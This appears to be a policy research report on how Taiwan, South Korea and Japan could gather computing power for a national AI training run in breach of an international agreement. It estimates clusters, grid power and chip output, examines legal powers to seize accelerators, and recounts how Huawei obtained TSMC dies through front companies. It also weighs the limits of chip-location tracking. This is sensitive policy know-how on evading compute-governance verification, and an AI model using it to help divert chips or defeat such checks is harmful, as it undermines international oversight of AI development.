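By Epoch AI's count, the United States and China have 82% of the computing power added since 2022, leaving 18% for all other countries. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that more than 60 very large data centres, some still under construction, represented about 12 million H100-equivalents in July 2026, or roughly 27% of the computing power deployed worldwide. That implies a world total of about 44 million H100-equivalents, of which the other countries' 18% is about 8 million.

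A crude way to divide those 8 million is by economic output. Japan produces about 6% of the output of all countries other than the United States and China, South Korea a little under 3%, and Taiwan a little over 1%. On that basis Japan would have about 500,000 H100-equivalents, South Korea 220,000 and Taiwan 100,000.

These estimates could be too low or too high. All three states are richer and more industrial than most of the countries in the comparison, so they may have more than their proportional share. But Malaysia and the Gulf states have attracted far more data centres than their economies would suggest, which leaves less for everyone else. The share going to countries other than the United States may also be shrinking, since 何 reports that the United States took 78% of new computing power in the first half of 2026.

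The clusters that owners have publicly described add up to much lower totals. In Japan, SoftBank said in 2025 that it had more than 10,000 GPUs, including over 4,000 from Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The national research institute AIST runs a machine with about 6,100 H200s, which are as fast as H100s at calculation but have more memory. The research institute RIKEN ordered about 2,100 Blackwell GPUs for 2026, and the cloud company Sakura Internet has a few thousand GPUs. Together, these equal about 30,000 H100s in computing power.

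In South Korea's largest disclosed purchase, the government paid three cloud companies in 2025 to buy about 13,000 GPUs, mostly Blackwell B200s. These are equivalent to about 28,000 H100s, and some of them serve the national model programme. A new national supercomputer with about 8,500 GPUs, due in 2026, and a cluster of about 1,000 B200s at SK Telecom bring the total to about 40,000 H100-equivalents.

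Taiwan's disclosed clusters were very small until recently. The national computing centre has about 1,800 H200s, and a few private clusters bring the total to perhaps 5,000 H100-equivalents. Two much larger sites were due to open by mid-2026, a 27-megawatt centre that Foxconn was building in Kaohsiung and a GMI Cloud centre with about 7,000 GPUs. If both opened on time, Taiwan's disclosed total is now about 50,000 H100-equivalents.

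The real figures probably lie between these totals and the estimates based on economic output. Universities, manufacturers and banks seldom announce buying a few hundred GPUs, and American cloud companies say little about how many chips they keep in Tokyo, Osaka or Seoul. Japan has by far the widest range, from 30,000 to 500,000, because it hosts large Amazon, Microsoft and Google facilities of unknown size.

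Foreign organisations may own some of the chips inside a country. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) describes a separate database that counts chips by owner instead of location. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Chinese companies and other American ones, such as xAI and CoreWeave, own much of the rest. Taiwanese, Korean and Japanese organisations therefore own less computing power than is located in the three states, and the difference is probably greatest in Japan.

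Governments directly control only a small part of the AI computing power in these states. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that companies' share of the world's AI supercomputing power rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. The performance of the fastest company systems grew 2.7-fold a year, compared with 1.9-fold for public ones. The paper describes Japan as a former leader in supercomputing that now plays a marginal role in AI. A breakout programme that relied on public machines would have perhaps 10,000 to 15,000 H100-equivalents in Japan, and fewer in Taiwan.

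### Planned data centres are not computing power

Some rankings published in 2025 placed South Korea among the world's leading AI powers, with about 5 million H100-equivalents, almost all of them from one data centre that had not been built. A May 2025 Epoch AI dataset lists this 3-gigawatt site in southwestern South Korea at 5.1 million H100-equivalents, with completion in 2028. The dataset labels the site "Planned" and calls the figure "a very rough estimate", based on the stated power capacity and the expected year of completion. Including the site in the national total gives South Korea more than 100 times the computing power of its disclosed clusters.

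The 5.1 million figure also assumes that chips will become more efficient by 2028. The same dataset lists a planned phase of xAI's Colossus 2 in Tennessee with 550,000 Nvidia chips, worth 1.4 million H100-equivalents. It would need an estimated 1,560 megawatts, or about 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. A planned Oracle cluster of 131,000 B200s would need about 0.9 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. At 1 kilowatt each, a 3-gigawatt site would hold 3 million H100-equivalents.

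The table below uses the same conversion wherever a developer has announced only a site's power capacity. The columns measure different things, and the projects within a cell may overlap, so the figures should not be added together.

| State | Operating | Under construction or due in 2026 | Announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 5,000 disclosed; perhaps 100,000 in total | About 45,000 at the Foxconn and GMI Cloud sites | 10,000–25,000 under a ministry scheme; about 70,000 more if Foxconn's site grows to 100 MW |
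| South Korea | 40,000 disclosed; perhaps 220,000 in total | About 100,000 at SK's Ulsan site, in stages to 2029 | 650,000 under the Nvidia plan; 1 million if Ulsan reaches 1 GW; 3 million at the southwestern site |
| Japan | 30,000 disclosed; perhaps 500,000 in total | About 200,000 at SoftBank's Sakai and Tomakomai sites | 3 million at a proposed campus in Toyama prefecture |

South Korea's most important plan is to acquire up to 260,000 Nvidia GPUs. Nvidia announced the plan in October 2025 and allotted 50,000 GPUs each to the government, Samsung, SK Group and Hyundai, and 60,000 to the internet company Naver. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later resigned, which raised doubts about the plan. In November 2026 the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said Nvidia had confirmed the plan, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia confirms planned supply of GPUs to S. Korea despite Huang's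 resignation* (2026).

The Korea Times report of the confirmation gave no figure for deliveries. The government's 13,000 GPUs from 2025 are the clearest evidence of chips that have arrived, and it is unclear whether they count towards the 260,000. Some of the companies have presumably received part of their allotment, but an estimate of South Korea's present capacity shouldn't include undelivered chips.

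If all 260,000 were full-size Blackwell GPUs at 2.5 H100-equivalents each, they would amount to 650,000 H100-equivalents, almost exactly what a 90-day training run at the high reference value of 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP would need. Naver's share alone would be 150,000 H100-equivalents, nearly enough for a 90-day run the size of Grok 4's. But the Blackwell family includes much weaker cards, and at least some of the Korean orders are for those. The five owners also want the chips for their own uses, such as factory automation and cloud services, and plan to install them in separate data centres.

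The plan would also matter less the longer it took, because the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of the TPU chips it makes with Google, three times the computing power of South Korea's whole plan. If deliveries stretch to 2030, the 260,000 GPUs would be far more valuable under an agreement that froze the AI frontier in 2026 than in an open race.

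SK Telecom's site in Ulsan, on the southeastern coast, is further along than most of the Korean projects. The company and Amazon Web Services broke ground there in August 2025. They planned about 100 megawatts and 60,000 GPUs, with the first 40 megawatts or so due in 2027 and the rest by 2029. SK has said it wants to expand the site to a gigawatt, ten times the capacity under construction.

Taiwan's government wants private companies to build most of its new computing capacity. Focus Taiwan's *MODA project aims to boost private investment in computing power* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the Ministry of Digital Affairs launched a scheme under which companies build, own and operate computing centres. It aims to add more than 10,000 GPUs' worth of capacity within a year. That is about 25,000 H100-equivalents if the ministry means Blackwell GPUs, at 2.5 H100-equivalents each, or 10,000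 if it means H100s. Although Taiwan packages most of the world's accelerators, even the larger figure is only about one-eightieth of Broadcom's TPU shipments in a single quarter.

### How scattered the chips are

A large training run works best on one tightly connected cluster, because the accelerators have to exchange results constantly. Of the clusters whose owners had disclosed their size by early 2026, Taiwan's largest was Foxconn's Kaohsiung site, at about 27,000 H100-equivalents when complete. South Korea's largest was probably NHN Cloud's batch of about 7,700 B200s, or 19,000 H100-equivalents, if they are all in one place. Japan's largest was SoftBank's Blackwell cluster, at about 10,000 H100-equivalents, though an American cloud company may have a larger one near Tokyo.

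Epoch AI names Colossus 2 as the world's largest AI data centre. If that site has reached the 1.4 million H100-equivalents listed for it in 2025, it has about 50 times the computing power of Foxconn's site and 140 times that of SoftBank's Blackwell cluster. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has only 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. On the same assumption, that would be about 100,000 H100-equivalents, still more than any disclosed site in Taiwan, South Korea or Japan.

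No disclosed site could complete a Grok 4-sized training run in 90 days, which would take 160,000 H100-equivalents. Foxconn's site comes close to the 32,000 needed for a 90-day run at the low reference value of 10²⁶ FLOP. Several sites could complete that smaller run if the government accepted a longer schedule or found a few thousand more chips.

A government could try to join several sites into one training run. American companies already train across more than one campus, using fast fibre links and methods that reduce how often the sites exchange data. Taiwan is small enough that delays between sites would be short. But clusters bought by different owners contain different chips and networks, and the slowest part tends to hold up the rest. Moving the accelerators to one building would often be easier, though it would take months and require a building with enough power.

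### The electricity a training run needs

A cluster of 160,000 H100-equivalents needs roughly 140 to 180 megawatts, at 0.9 to 1.1 kilowatts each including cooling. It would need about 220 megawatts if it used only actual H100s, which use more power for the same work. A 90-day run would need about 30 megawatts at the low reference value and about 640 at the high one.

These are small amounts for a national grid. Demand peaks at about 41 gigawatts in Taiwan, 97 in South Korea and 165 in Japan, so 160 megawatts is about 0.4%, 0.2% and 0.1% of those peaks. TSMC's factories use about 3 gigawatts on average. Over 90 days the run would consume about 350 gigawatt-hours, which might cost around $40 million, compared with more than $3 billion for the accelerators.

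Delivering the power to one site is harder. A 160-megawatt data centre needs a high-voltage line, a substation and large transformers, and in much of the world new transformers take two years or more to arrive. A state in a hurry would look for a site that already has them, such as a disused factory, a steelworks with electric furnaces, or a power station with room next to it.

Japan has already converted part of a factory site into an AI data centre. Sharp used to make television panels at a huge factory in Sakai, near Osaka. SoftBank bought part of the site for a data centre planned at about 150 megawatts, and the telecoms company KDDI opened a smaller AI data centre in another part in January 2026, less than a year after completing its purchase. For a breakout, a conversion like KDDI's is a better guide to timing than an ordinary data centre project.

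### Taiwan's grid

Taiwan imports more than 95% of its energy and generates nearly half its electricity from liquefied natural gas. The law requires importers to hold only 11 days' supply of gas, rising to 14 in 2027. Coal stocks last longer. Taiwan's grid isn't connected to any other country's, so it can't import electricity.

Taiwan also closed its last nuclear reactor in May 2025. It had a capacity of about 950 megawatts, enough for roughly six clusters of the size discussed here. In a referendum three months later, most voters supported restarting it, but too few people voted in favour to make the result valid. The state power company, Taipower, has since been working on a restart. The reactor needs safety checks and new equipment, so it is unlikely to restart before about 2028.

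Northern Taiwan uses more electricity than it generates and depends on transmission lines from the centre and south. In 2024 Taipower stopped approving new data centres above 5 megawatts in Taoyuan and further north. This rules out large new sites in the region where most of the island's technology companies have their headquarters, and it helps explain why Foxconn chose Kaohsiung, in the far south. A 160-megawatt site in southern Taiwan would be possible, but it would compete with TSMC's newest factories for lines and power stations. In an emergency the government could ration electricity to other industries. Cutting TSMC's supply by 5% would free enough power for the site, but it would somewhat reduce the chip production that the breakout might depend on.

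### South Korea's and Japan's grids

South Korea has plenty of power stations but too few transmission lines to the places that need electricity. The Seoul region uses about 40% of the country's power and hosts most of its data centres. Nuclear and coal plants on the east coast can produce up to about 17 gigawatts, but the lines to the capital can carry only about 11. Residents and local governments have delayed a new line for years. The planned chip factories at Yongin, south of Seoul, may eventually need around 15 gigawatts and will compete with data centres for any new capacity.

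Since 2024, a developer in South Korea wanting 10 megawatts or more has had to pass a grid impact assessment, which makes approval near Seoul difficult. Power is much less scarce close to the power stations. Ulsan has nuclear plants nearby, and SK's site there is next to a large gas-fired plant owned by the same group. South Korea could therefore probably supply 160 megawatts at one site sooner than Taiwan could, if the site were on the southeastern coast.

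The largest obstacle to new data centres in Japan is the wait for a grid connection. Developers have asked utilities for many gigawatts around Tokyo and Osaka, some of it for projects that may never go ahead. In Inzai, a data centre district east of Tokyo, some new applicants have faced waits of five to ten years. Japan also has a 50-hertz grid in the east and a 60-hertz grid in the west. Converters can pass only about 2 gigawatts between them, so spare power in one half of the country is of limited use in the other.

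A government can change who goes first in the queue for grid connections more quickly than it can build a power line. Japan has many old industrial sites and has been restarting nuclear reactors, including one at the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant in January 2026. It could probably find 160 megawatts at one site within months, and 640 with more difficulty.

### Gas and helium through the Strait of Hormuz

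The 2026 war in Iran tested this dependence on imported fuel by disrupting shipments of gas and helium through the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. Before the war, Qatar supplied about a third of Taiwan's LNG, roughly 15% of South Korea's and about 5% of Japan's. Taiwan was the most exposed, because it also generated the largest share of its electricity from gas and had some of the smallest reserves. In April 2026 Epoch AI judged that a prolonged crisis would probably not derail the worldwide expansion of AI computing power, although it could slow data centre construction.

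A fuel shortage would not necessarily stop a training run. An efficient gas-fired plant producing 160 megawatts burns about 500 tonnes of LNG a day. Over 90 days it would burn about 46,000 tonnes, less than the 70,000-plus tonnes that one large LNG tanker carries. A government could keep the data centre running through a long disruption by reserving fuel for it, even while rationing electricity for everyone else. Blackouts and unstable voltage would still be a danger if the site drew power from the public grid. In Taiwan, a blockade that stopped every tanker would cause far bigger problems within weeks, and few governments would put a training run ahead of hospitals and water pumps.

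Chip factories use helium to cool wafers and check equipment for leaks, and for some steps they have no good substitute. Data centres don't need helium to run accelerators, so a shortage wouldn't affect computing power already installed. Qatar produced about 30% of the world's helium before the war and supplied roughly two-thirds of South Korea's imports. Liquid helium slowly boils away in its containers, so companies can't easily stockpile many months' supply. Samsung and SK Hynix can recycle some of what they use and buy more from the United States, but a long interruption would reduce the supply of memory for new accelerators.

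## Redirecting chips from the production line to national use

Taiwan's factories make enough AI accelerators roughly every two days for a training run the size of Grok 4's. Nearly all of them belong to foreign customers and leave the island soon after testing. If the government kept them, one day's output would provide more computing power than all of Taiwan's disclosed clusters combined. This is the strongest argument that chip production gives a state breakout capacity, though the case that the state would have enough chips is much stronger than the case that it could make them work.

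### How much Taiwan produces in a week

The last quarter with complete sales data is the fourth quarter of 2025. For that quarter, Epoch AI estimates how much buyers spent on each type of accelerator and how much computing power a dollar bought, compared with an H100 at its 2025 price of $26,000. The number sold follows from these:

H100-equivalents sold = spending × relative performance per dollar ÷ $26,000

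Buyers spent $32 billion on Nvidia's GB300, which gave 2.33 times as much performance per dollar as the H100, so they got about 2.9 million H100-equivalents. All chip types together come to about 5.4 million. A rougher estimate of about 4 million comes from Epoch AI's figures for all the computing power ever sold, which rose from about 16 million H100-equivalents at the end of September 2025 to 20 million at the end of December.

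Josh You reports growth of 2.5-fold a year in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. At that rate, output doubles in three quarters, which gives 8 to 11 million H100-equivalents for the third quarter of 2026. As a check, the sales that Epoch AI lists for the third quarter of 2024 add up to 1.36 million, and two years of growth at the same rate gives 8.5 million. Growth may have slowed since 2024, though the signs are weak. Nine million is a reasonable central figure.

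Taiwan probably packages about 85% of this. TSMC's 90% share of advanced packaging would suggest slightly more, but Huawei's accelerators come from Chinese plants and a few other designs go through South Korea or the United States. Taiwan's weekly output is then:

9 million × 0.85 ÷ 13 ≈ 590,000 H100-equivalents

At the central rate, Taiwan would take about 1.9 days to produce the 160,000 H100-equivalents needed for a 90-day run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This would rise to 2.3 days with world output of 8 million and a Taiwanese share of 80%, and fall to 1.5 days with 11 million and 90%. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, most of its estimates could be wrong by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. Even if world output were lower than 8 million by that factor, production would take less than four days. The 640,000 H100-equivalents for the high reference value of 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP would take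 about eight days at the central rate.

Some finished accelerators are also waiting in Taiwan at any moment, as bare packages, circuit boards or complete servers. No public source counts them. Epoch AI works out Nvidia's and AMD's inventories from their balance sheets, which give a value in dollars but don't show where the goods are. Multiplying weekly output by the number of weeks that finished goods wait gives a rough estimate. Companies usually send such expensive products by air, so a wait of one to three weeks seems likely, which gives 0.6 to 1.8 million H100-equivalents. A government could therefore have enough chips for the run on the first day.

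### From finished chips to a working cluster

This stock contains several incompatible kinds of chips. Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 made up about 73% of the computing power sold in the last quarter of 2025, by the same calculation as above. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips made up much of the rest, and they need different servers, networks and software. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) reports that TSMC makes custom chips for the five largest American cloud companies and that such chips would be in almost 28% of AI servers shipped in 2026. A government would do best to take only Nvidia's current generation. If that generation is now 60% of Taiwan's output, the 160,000 H100-equivalents would take about three days to produce.

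The redirected chips would amount to about 64,000 B300s, enough to fill roughly 890 racks of 72. Taiwanese companies could build these racks, and they also make much of the world's server cooling and power equipment. But they now do much of their final assembly for American customers in Mexico and Texas, so Taiwan exports many accelerators as boards that are installed in racks abroad. The government might therefore have far more accelerators than racks to put them in.

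To work as one machine, the racks in a cluster this large need thousands of network switches and well over 100,000 optical transceivers, which convert electrical signals to light. Chinese and American companies supply most of the transceivers, largely from factories in China and Southeast Asia. A shortage of transceivers or cooling parts could delay the cluster for longer than it took to collect the accelerators.

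Firmware and drivers, the software that controls the hardware, are a smaller obstacle than they may appear. Nvidia's accelerators run only firmware that Nvidia has signed, so the government couldn't write its own. But customers around the world already run Blackwell chips with software that doesn't need Nvidia's ongoing permission. Nvidia had not recorded any sales of the newer Rubin generation by the end of July 2026, according to Epoch AI, so most of the chips made in the third quarter were probably still Blackwells. Rubin chips on the production line would be harder to use, because fewer people outside Nvidia have run them.

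Nvidia probably couldn't switch the chips off from a distance either. When Chinese regulators questioned it in July 2025 about alleged backdoors in its H20 chip, it strongly denied there were any, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the American think tank CSIS. Nvidia could still refuse repairs, spare parts, updates and advice, which matter in a long training run on new hardware. When Meta trained Llama 3 on about 16,000 H100s in 2024, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about half of them caused by faulty GPUs or their memory. At the same rate per chip, 64,000 B300s would have about 30 interruptions a day. A government that had kept an extra day's output of chips could easily replace the broken ones, but its engineers would have to find each fault without Nvidia's help.

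Those engineers would also have to be willing to help. An official can order a warehouse not to ship its goods and have a few guards enforce the order, but getting a cluster running takes skilled work from people at TSMC, the server makers and the cloud companies, many of whom have careers that depend on American customers. Foreign investors own roughly 70% of TSMC, while the government's fund holds about 6%. TSMC's managers would know that the company could lose customers if it let the government take their chips. Some staff would help in a war or out of patriotism, but few seem likely to do so in peacetime for a programme that broke an agreement Taiwan had signed.

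### How output would fall without Korean memory

If South Korea stopped shipping HBM on the day Taiwan began keeping the chips, output would continue for a while. Packaging, assembly and testing take about eight weeks, so at 590,000 H100-equivalents a week, about 4.7 million would already be between packaging and delivery, including finished chips.

How long Taiwan could keep packaging new accelerators depends on how much HBM is already there. No public figure exists, but the stock is probably modest because HBM is so scarce that buyers use it as soon as they get it. Suppose it would last four weeks on average. Different accelerators use different stacks, so some products would run out before others, for example a third after two weeks, a third after four and a third after six. After that, Taiwan would have only Micron's HBM from Taichung, which might meet a tenth of the normal need if the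 American company kept its plants running.

The table below compares this case with a much worse one, in which output also falls by a quarter every week because foreign parts, machine servicing and cooperation are all lost at once. The rates of decline are assumptions, chosen to show how much the results depend on them.

| Week after Korean memory stops | Only memory is missing: output that week | Total so far | Wider disruption: output that week | Total so far |
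|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 590,000 | 0.6 million | 590,000 | 0.6 million |
| 4 | 590,000 | 2.4 million | 250,000 | 1.6 million |
| 8 | 590,000 | 4.7 million | 80,000 | 2.1 million |
| 10 | 590,000 | 5.9 million | 45,000 | 2.2 million |
| 12 | 390,000 | 6.7 million | 25,000 | 2.3 million |
| 14 | 200,000 | 7.1 million | 14,000 | 2.3 million |
| 16 | 60,000 | 7.2 million | 8,000 | 2.3 million |

Even the worse case yields about 14 times the 160,000 H100-equivalents, so losing Korean memory wouldn't prevent one large training run. It would matter much more over the following year, as the rest of the world's computing power kept growing while Taiwan's stood still. Taiwan would have to choose between using the chips for experiments, for a second model or for running the first one. If South Korea joined the breakout, memory would keep arriving and the decline in the table's first case would not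 begin until something else ran out.

Power and data centre capacity would limit Taiwan well before the memory ran out. The 2.3 million H100-equivalents in the worse case would need at least 2 gigawatts of electricity, and Taiwan has no data centre close to that size, so most of the seized accelerators would sit unused.

### What South Korea and Japan could keep

South Korea could collect the memory for the same training run about as fast as Taiwan could collect the accelerators. A B300 has eight HBM stacks and is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, so world output of roughly 690,000 H100-equivalents a week uses about 2.2 million stacks. Korean companies make around 80% of these, or 1.8 million a week. The 64,000 B300s for the training run need 512,000 stacks, which Korean companies make in about two days.

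South Korea makes few complete accelerators, and memory chips can't train AI models on their own. Keeping its memory chips would mostly stop other countries from finishing accelerators, and South Korea would gain few of its own. Its quickest source of computing power would be Nvidia systems that Korean companies had imported but not yet installed.

Japan would gain even less. It could hold back chipmaking materials and machines, but it would still be years away from producing an accelerator with them. The accelerators in Japanese ports and warehouses are nearly all imports on their way to Japanese data centres, so taking them would change who used them without adding to the country's total.

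### Legal powers to stop exports and take goods

All three governments can stop exports more easily than they can seize goods. An export ban keeps a chip in the country but leaves Nvidia as its owner, so the government would need a second legal power to use the chip.

Taiwan's Foreign Trade Act allows the government to suspend exports of particular goods during a war, a threat to national security or a severe shortage. Exporters already need permits to send advanced chips to many destinations. In September 2025, during a dispute over the status of Taiwan's office in South Africa, the government announced that chip exports to that country would need permits. It suspended the plan within days.

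The government needs something closer to an emergency to take goods. Under the Military Requisition Act, Taiwan's armed forces can take property they need once the government has ordered a wartime mobilisation. The president can also issue an emergency decree to avert an imminent danger to the state, but it lapses unless the legislature, where opposition parties have held a majority since 2024, confirms it within ten days. The government can still act fast when the public supports it. In January 2020 it banned the export of face masks and, a week later, began requisitioning the entire output of mask factories under its law on infectious diseases. Those factories belonged mostly to local firms, and no foreign power had much reason to object.

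South Korea's Price Stabilization Act gives ministers an unusually broad peacetime power to issue orders to producers about output, supply and exports when a shortage threatens the economy. In March 2020 the government used it to make mask producers sell 80% of their output through public channels and to ban nearly all mask exports. Applying the law to HBM would stretch its purpose, which is to protect consumers and the economy from shortages. The country's Requisition Act covers materials and facilities needed for military operations, but only in wartime or a comparable emergency.

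Japan's government can require export licences under the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act, as it did in 2019 for three chipmaking materials going to South Korea. Its power to take goods is narrower. The Self-Defense Forces Act lets prefectural governors requisition supplies at the military's request after an order to defend the country against attack. The Economic Security Promotion Act of 2022 treats semiconductors as critical goods and supports their supply through subsidies and stockpiles, but it gives the government no general power to seize chips.

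Requisition laws generally apply to all property on a state's territory except diplomatic property, whoever owns it. However, a 1946 treaty between the United States and the Republic of China, which still applies to Taiwan, requires prompt payment of just and effective compensation for property taken from American companies. Japan's 1953 treaty with the United States has a similar rule, and the free trade agreement between South Korea and the United States also lets investors take such disputes to international arbitration. These treaties don't prevent a seizure, and the compensation would be affordable. At the GB300's price in late 2025, accelerators with the computing power of 160,000 H100s cost about $1.8 billion.

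It isn't always obvious whom the government would have to compensate. Epoch AI notes that Google's and Amazon's manufacturing partners hold the stocks of finished chips, and that for Amazon's Trainium chips these partners include Alchip, a Taiwanese company. A seized chip could therefore legally belong to a Taiwanese company even though an American cloud company bore the loss, and the American government would be unlikely to care much about who legally owned the chip.

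### How TSMC's dies reached Huawei

The only large known case of a foundry's chips reaching a forbidden user involved TSMC and the Chinese company Huawei. US rules cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020. In October 2024, analysts at TechInsights took apart one of Huawei's Ascend 910B accelerators and found a logic die that TSMC had made. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose order matched the die, and informed the US and Taiwanese governments. Sophgo denied having any business with Huawei.

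CSIS writes that Huawei allegedly obtained more than two million TSMC chips through front companies. IFP, another American think tank, also puts Huawei's purchases through shell companies at more than two million dies. It separately says that TSMC made over three million advanced dies for Chinese companies' AI efforts, but that figure covers more than Huawei's purchases, and only some of that production broke US rules.

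IFP estimates that Huawei's stockpiles were enough for about one million Ascend 910C accelerators, which use two dies each. In its sales data, Epoch AI rates each 910C at about 0.77 H100-equivalents. In theory, the diverted dies could provide about 770,000 H100-equivalents, nearly five times what a 90-day run the size of Grok 4's requires. Huawei also needed high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and it had time to buy it. News of the US controls on HBM leaked almost six months before they took effect in December 2024, and IFP says Huawei stockpiled a year's supply. In the last quarter of 2024, about 38% of the world's HBM went to buyers other than the four large American designers that Epoch AI tracks, which fits the reports of Chinese stockpiling.

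The case is strong evidence that a foundry's ordinary checks on its customers are not enough. TSMC could examine the design and the company placing the order, but it could not reliably tell from either who would use the dies. Someone outside TSMC discovered the problem by opening a finished product, and by then Huawei had a large stock. Early in 2025 the US government introduced the foundry due diligence rule, which presumes that an advanced logic chip is a restricted AI chip unless an approved company designed it or a trusted packager confirms that it falls below set limits. A $1 billion fine for TSMC was also under discussion that year.

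An agreement to limit AI would need to track accelerators further than this, from the foundry to the data centre. A 2025 US bill, the Chip Security Act, would have required advanced AI chips to report their location. CSIS estimates that this would cost a company like Nvidia less than $1 million for the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for a network of servers to check locations against. But critics quoted in its analysis object that a chip's location reveals little about what it is doing. This objection is especially strong for Taiwan, where a seized accelerator and one in a lawful data centre would both correctly report being in Taiwan, so inspectors would also need to know which chips should have left.

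Public statistics are too imprecise to reveal a gap of 160,000 H100-equivalents, about 2% of what Taiwan packages in a quarter. But customers know how many chips they have ordered, and with demand far above supply, Nvidia and the cloud companies would probably ask about missing deliveries within days. An open seizure would be detected almost immediately, since the government would have to announce an export ban or serve an order on the warehouses.

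Huawei had designed the chip itself, so it had the firmware, the software and a large staff who knew the hardware, and lacked only a factory. Taiwan's government would have the factory and the finished chips but would need to run another company's design without that company's help. Huawei also collected its dies over many months while TSMC's suppliers and customers carried on as normal. A government that openly seized accelerators would have to build its cluster after the foreign companies that supply parts, software and repairs had learned what it was doing.

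## Making AI chips without foreign designs, machines and software

The accelerators that Taiwan could seize in the first weeks would be enough for one large training run, but a state that wanted to keep training would need new ones. By then, foreign companies might have stopped supplying it with machines, spare parts and software. None of the three states can make an accelerator alone. Each state's output would then depend on how fast its factories declined and whether it already had its own chip design.

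### How long a chip factory runs without service

EUV scanners could be the first machines to stop working. In May 2024 Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported that ASML could remotely shut down its machines in Taiwan if China invaded. Taipei Times (2024) links this ability to the regular servicing and updates the machines need. TNW (2024) adds that ASML could trigger a shutdown through those software updates, and that the company declined to comment. heise online's *In case China invades Taiwan* reports that TSMC can also shut the machines down remotely.

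All these accounts rely on Bloomberg's sources, and there is no public case of anyone using the switch. If the switch depends on updates, a factory might block it by disconnecting its scanners, but it would then lose the updates. Samsung and SK Hynix use the same family of machines, so the risk is presumably similar in South Korea.

Without a shutdown, the decline would be slower. EUV scanners work only 80–85% of the time even with full support, compared with over 95% for older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) scanners, according to *Inside ASML*, an investors' newsletter by The Dutch Investors. Parts such as the mirror that collects the light wear out and must be replaced regularly. ASML says it meets more than 99% of requests for parts within 24 hours and stores spares close to its customers' machines. A government could seize the spares on its territory, and most of the service engineers in Taiwan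 and South Korea are locals who might stay. The engineers would still lose the help of specialists in the Netherlands and eventually run out of parts that only ASML's suppliers make.

ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* reports that ASML and Tokyo Electron keep staff in chip factories full-time, and that some experts expect China's advanced machines to be unusable within a year without those staff. Two Chinese memory makers fared very differently after losing American support. When the United States restricted exports to Fujian Jinhua in October 2018, American engineers left within days, and the company reportedly stopped production within about five months. YMTC lost its American support staff in October 2022 but kept its lines running and later brought out a new generation of flash memory. Jinhua had barely begun production, whereas YMTC had experienced engineers and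 a working process. TSMC and Samsung are more like YMTC in this respect, but they use EUV machines, which neither Chinese company did.

Even a few months would be enough to print the logic dies for one training run. The B300 dies for a 90-day run the size of Grok 4's take about 3,200 wafers. If each wafer needs about 14 EUV exposures and a scanner can make 1,500 exposures a day, one scanner could expose them all in 30 days, and TSMC has well over 100 scanners. It would be harder to keep every other kind of machine on the line working for the three or four months it takes to process a wafer.

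### Software licences, chemicals and designs

Chip design software usually runs on the customer's own computers with a licence key that expires after a fixed term, often about three years. A supplier that cut off a country could end updates and support at once, but installed copies would mostly keep working until their keys expired. The United States told the three main suppliers to stop sales to China in May 2025 and withdrew the order about six weeks later, before much damage could appear. Losing the software would hurt new designs most, since a factory can keep making chips from a finished design without it.

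Chemicals would run short within months in Taiwan and South Korea if Japan joined the cutoff. Photoresists spoil, so factories can't store several years' supply. Japan's 2019 licensing rules for South Korea covered EUV photoresist and hydrogen fluoride, but Samsung and SK Hynix kept producing by drawing on stocks, buying resist from a Belgian plant and switching some of their hydrogen fluoride to Korean suppliers. But Japan continued to approve many shipments, so the episode is weak evidence of what a complete ban would do.

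Gases have been easier to replace. Ukraine supplied roughly half the world's chip-grade neon before Russia's invasion in 2022, and chipmakers coped with the lost supply by drawing on stocks, recycling neon and buying it elsewhere.

Losing access to foreign chip designs would matter least at the start, because the foundry already holds the masks for the chips it is making. TSMC could keep making Nvidia's dies without any more files from Nvidia. It would have no right to do so and would be limited to the existing version, but that version is among the best training chips in the world. Worn or damaged masks would eventually need replacing, which TSMC also does itself.

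Programming tools become a problem only when the hardware changes. Nvidia's CUDA software, which most training code relies on, would keep working on Nvidia chips. PyTorch, the most common framework for that code, is open source, so no supplier can withdraw it. But someone has to write the compiler and libraries that connect PyTorch to any new national chip, and this has proved very hard. Huawei released CANN, its equivalent of CUDA, in 2018. Epoch AI reports that when the Chinese developer DeepSeek later tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips, it couldn't complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia chips.

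### South Korea's nearly complete chain

Samsung is the only company in the three states with a leading-edge foundry, HBM production and advanced packaging. South Korea also has some machine makers, including Hanmi Semiconductor, which makes many of the machines that bond HBM stacks. The country depends on foreign suppliers for EUV scanners, most other front-end machines, and design software.

The share of working chips from Samsung's 2 nm process rose from about 30% in mid-2025 to the fifties in January 2026 and close to 60% by September, according to industry sources cited by 鲍 in *三星电子2纳米良率接近60%，剑指台积电力争科技巨头订单*. The production line is in Hwaseong, south of Seoul, and mainly makes Samsung's own phone processor. Some tests found that this processor used more power than Qualcomm's competing chip, and Samsung planned to start production with a more efficient version of the process by the end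 of 2026.

Yields near 60% on a phone processor would be much lower on a large AI die, because a bigger die is more likely to contain a defect. A common approximation is:

yield = e^(−A × D)

A is the area of the die and D is the number of fatal defects per unit of area. Assuming the phone processor measures 1.2 square centimetres, a 60% yield implies 0.43 defects per square centimetre. A die of 4 square centimetres would then yield 18%, and one of 8, about the size of each die in a B300, only 3%. Designers get considerably higher yields by including spare circuits and switching off faulty ones. Smaller dies, or Samsung's more mature 4 nm process, would still be better for a Korean accelerator.

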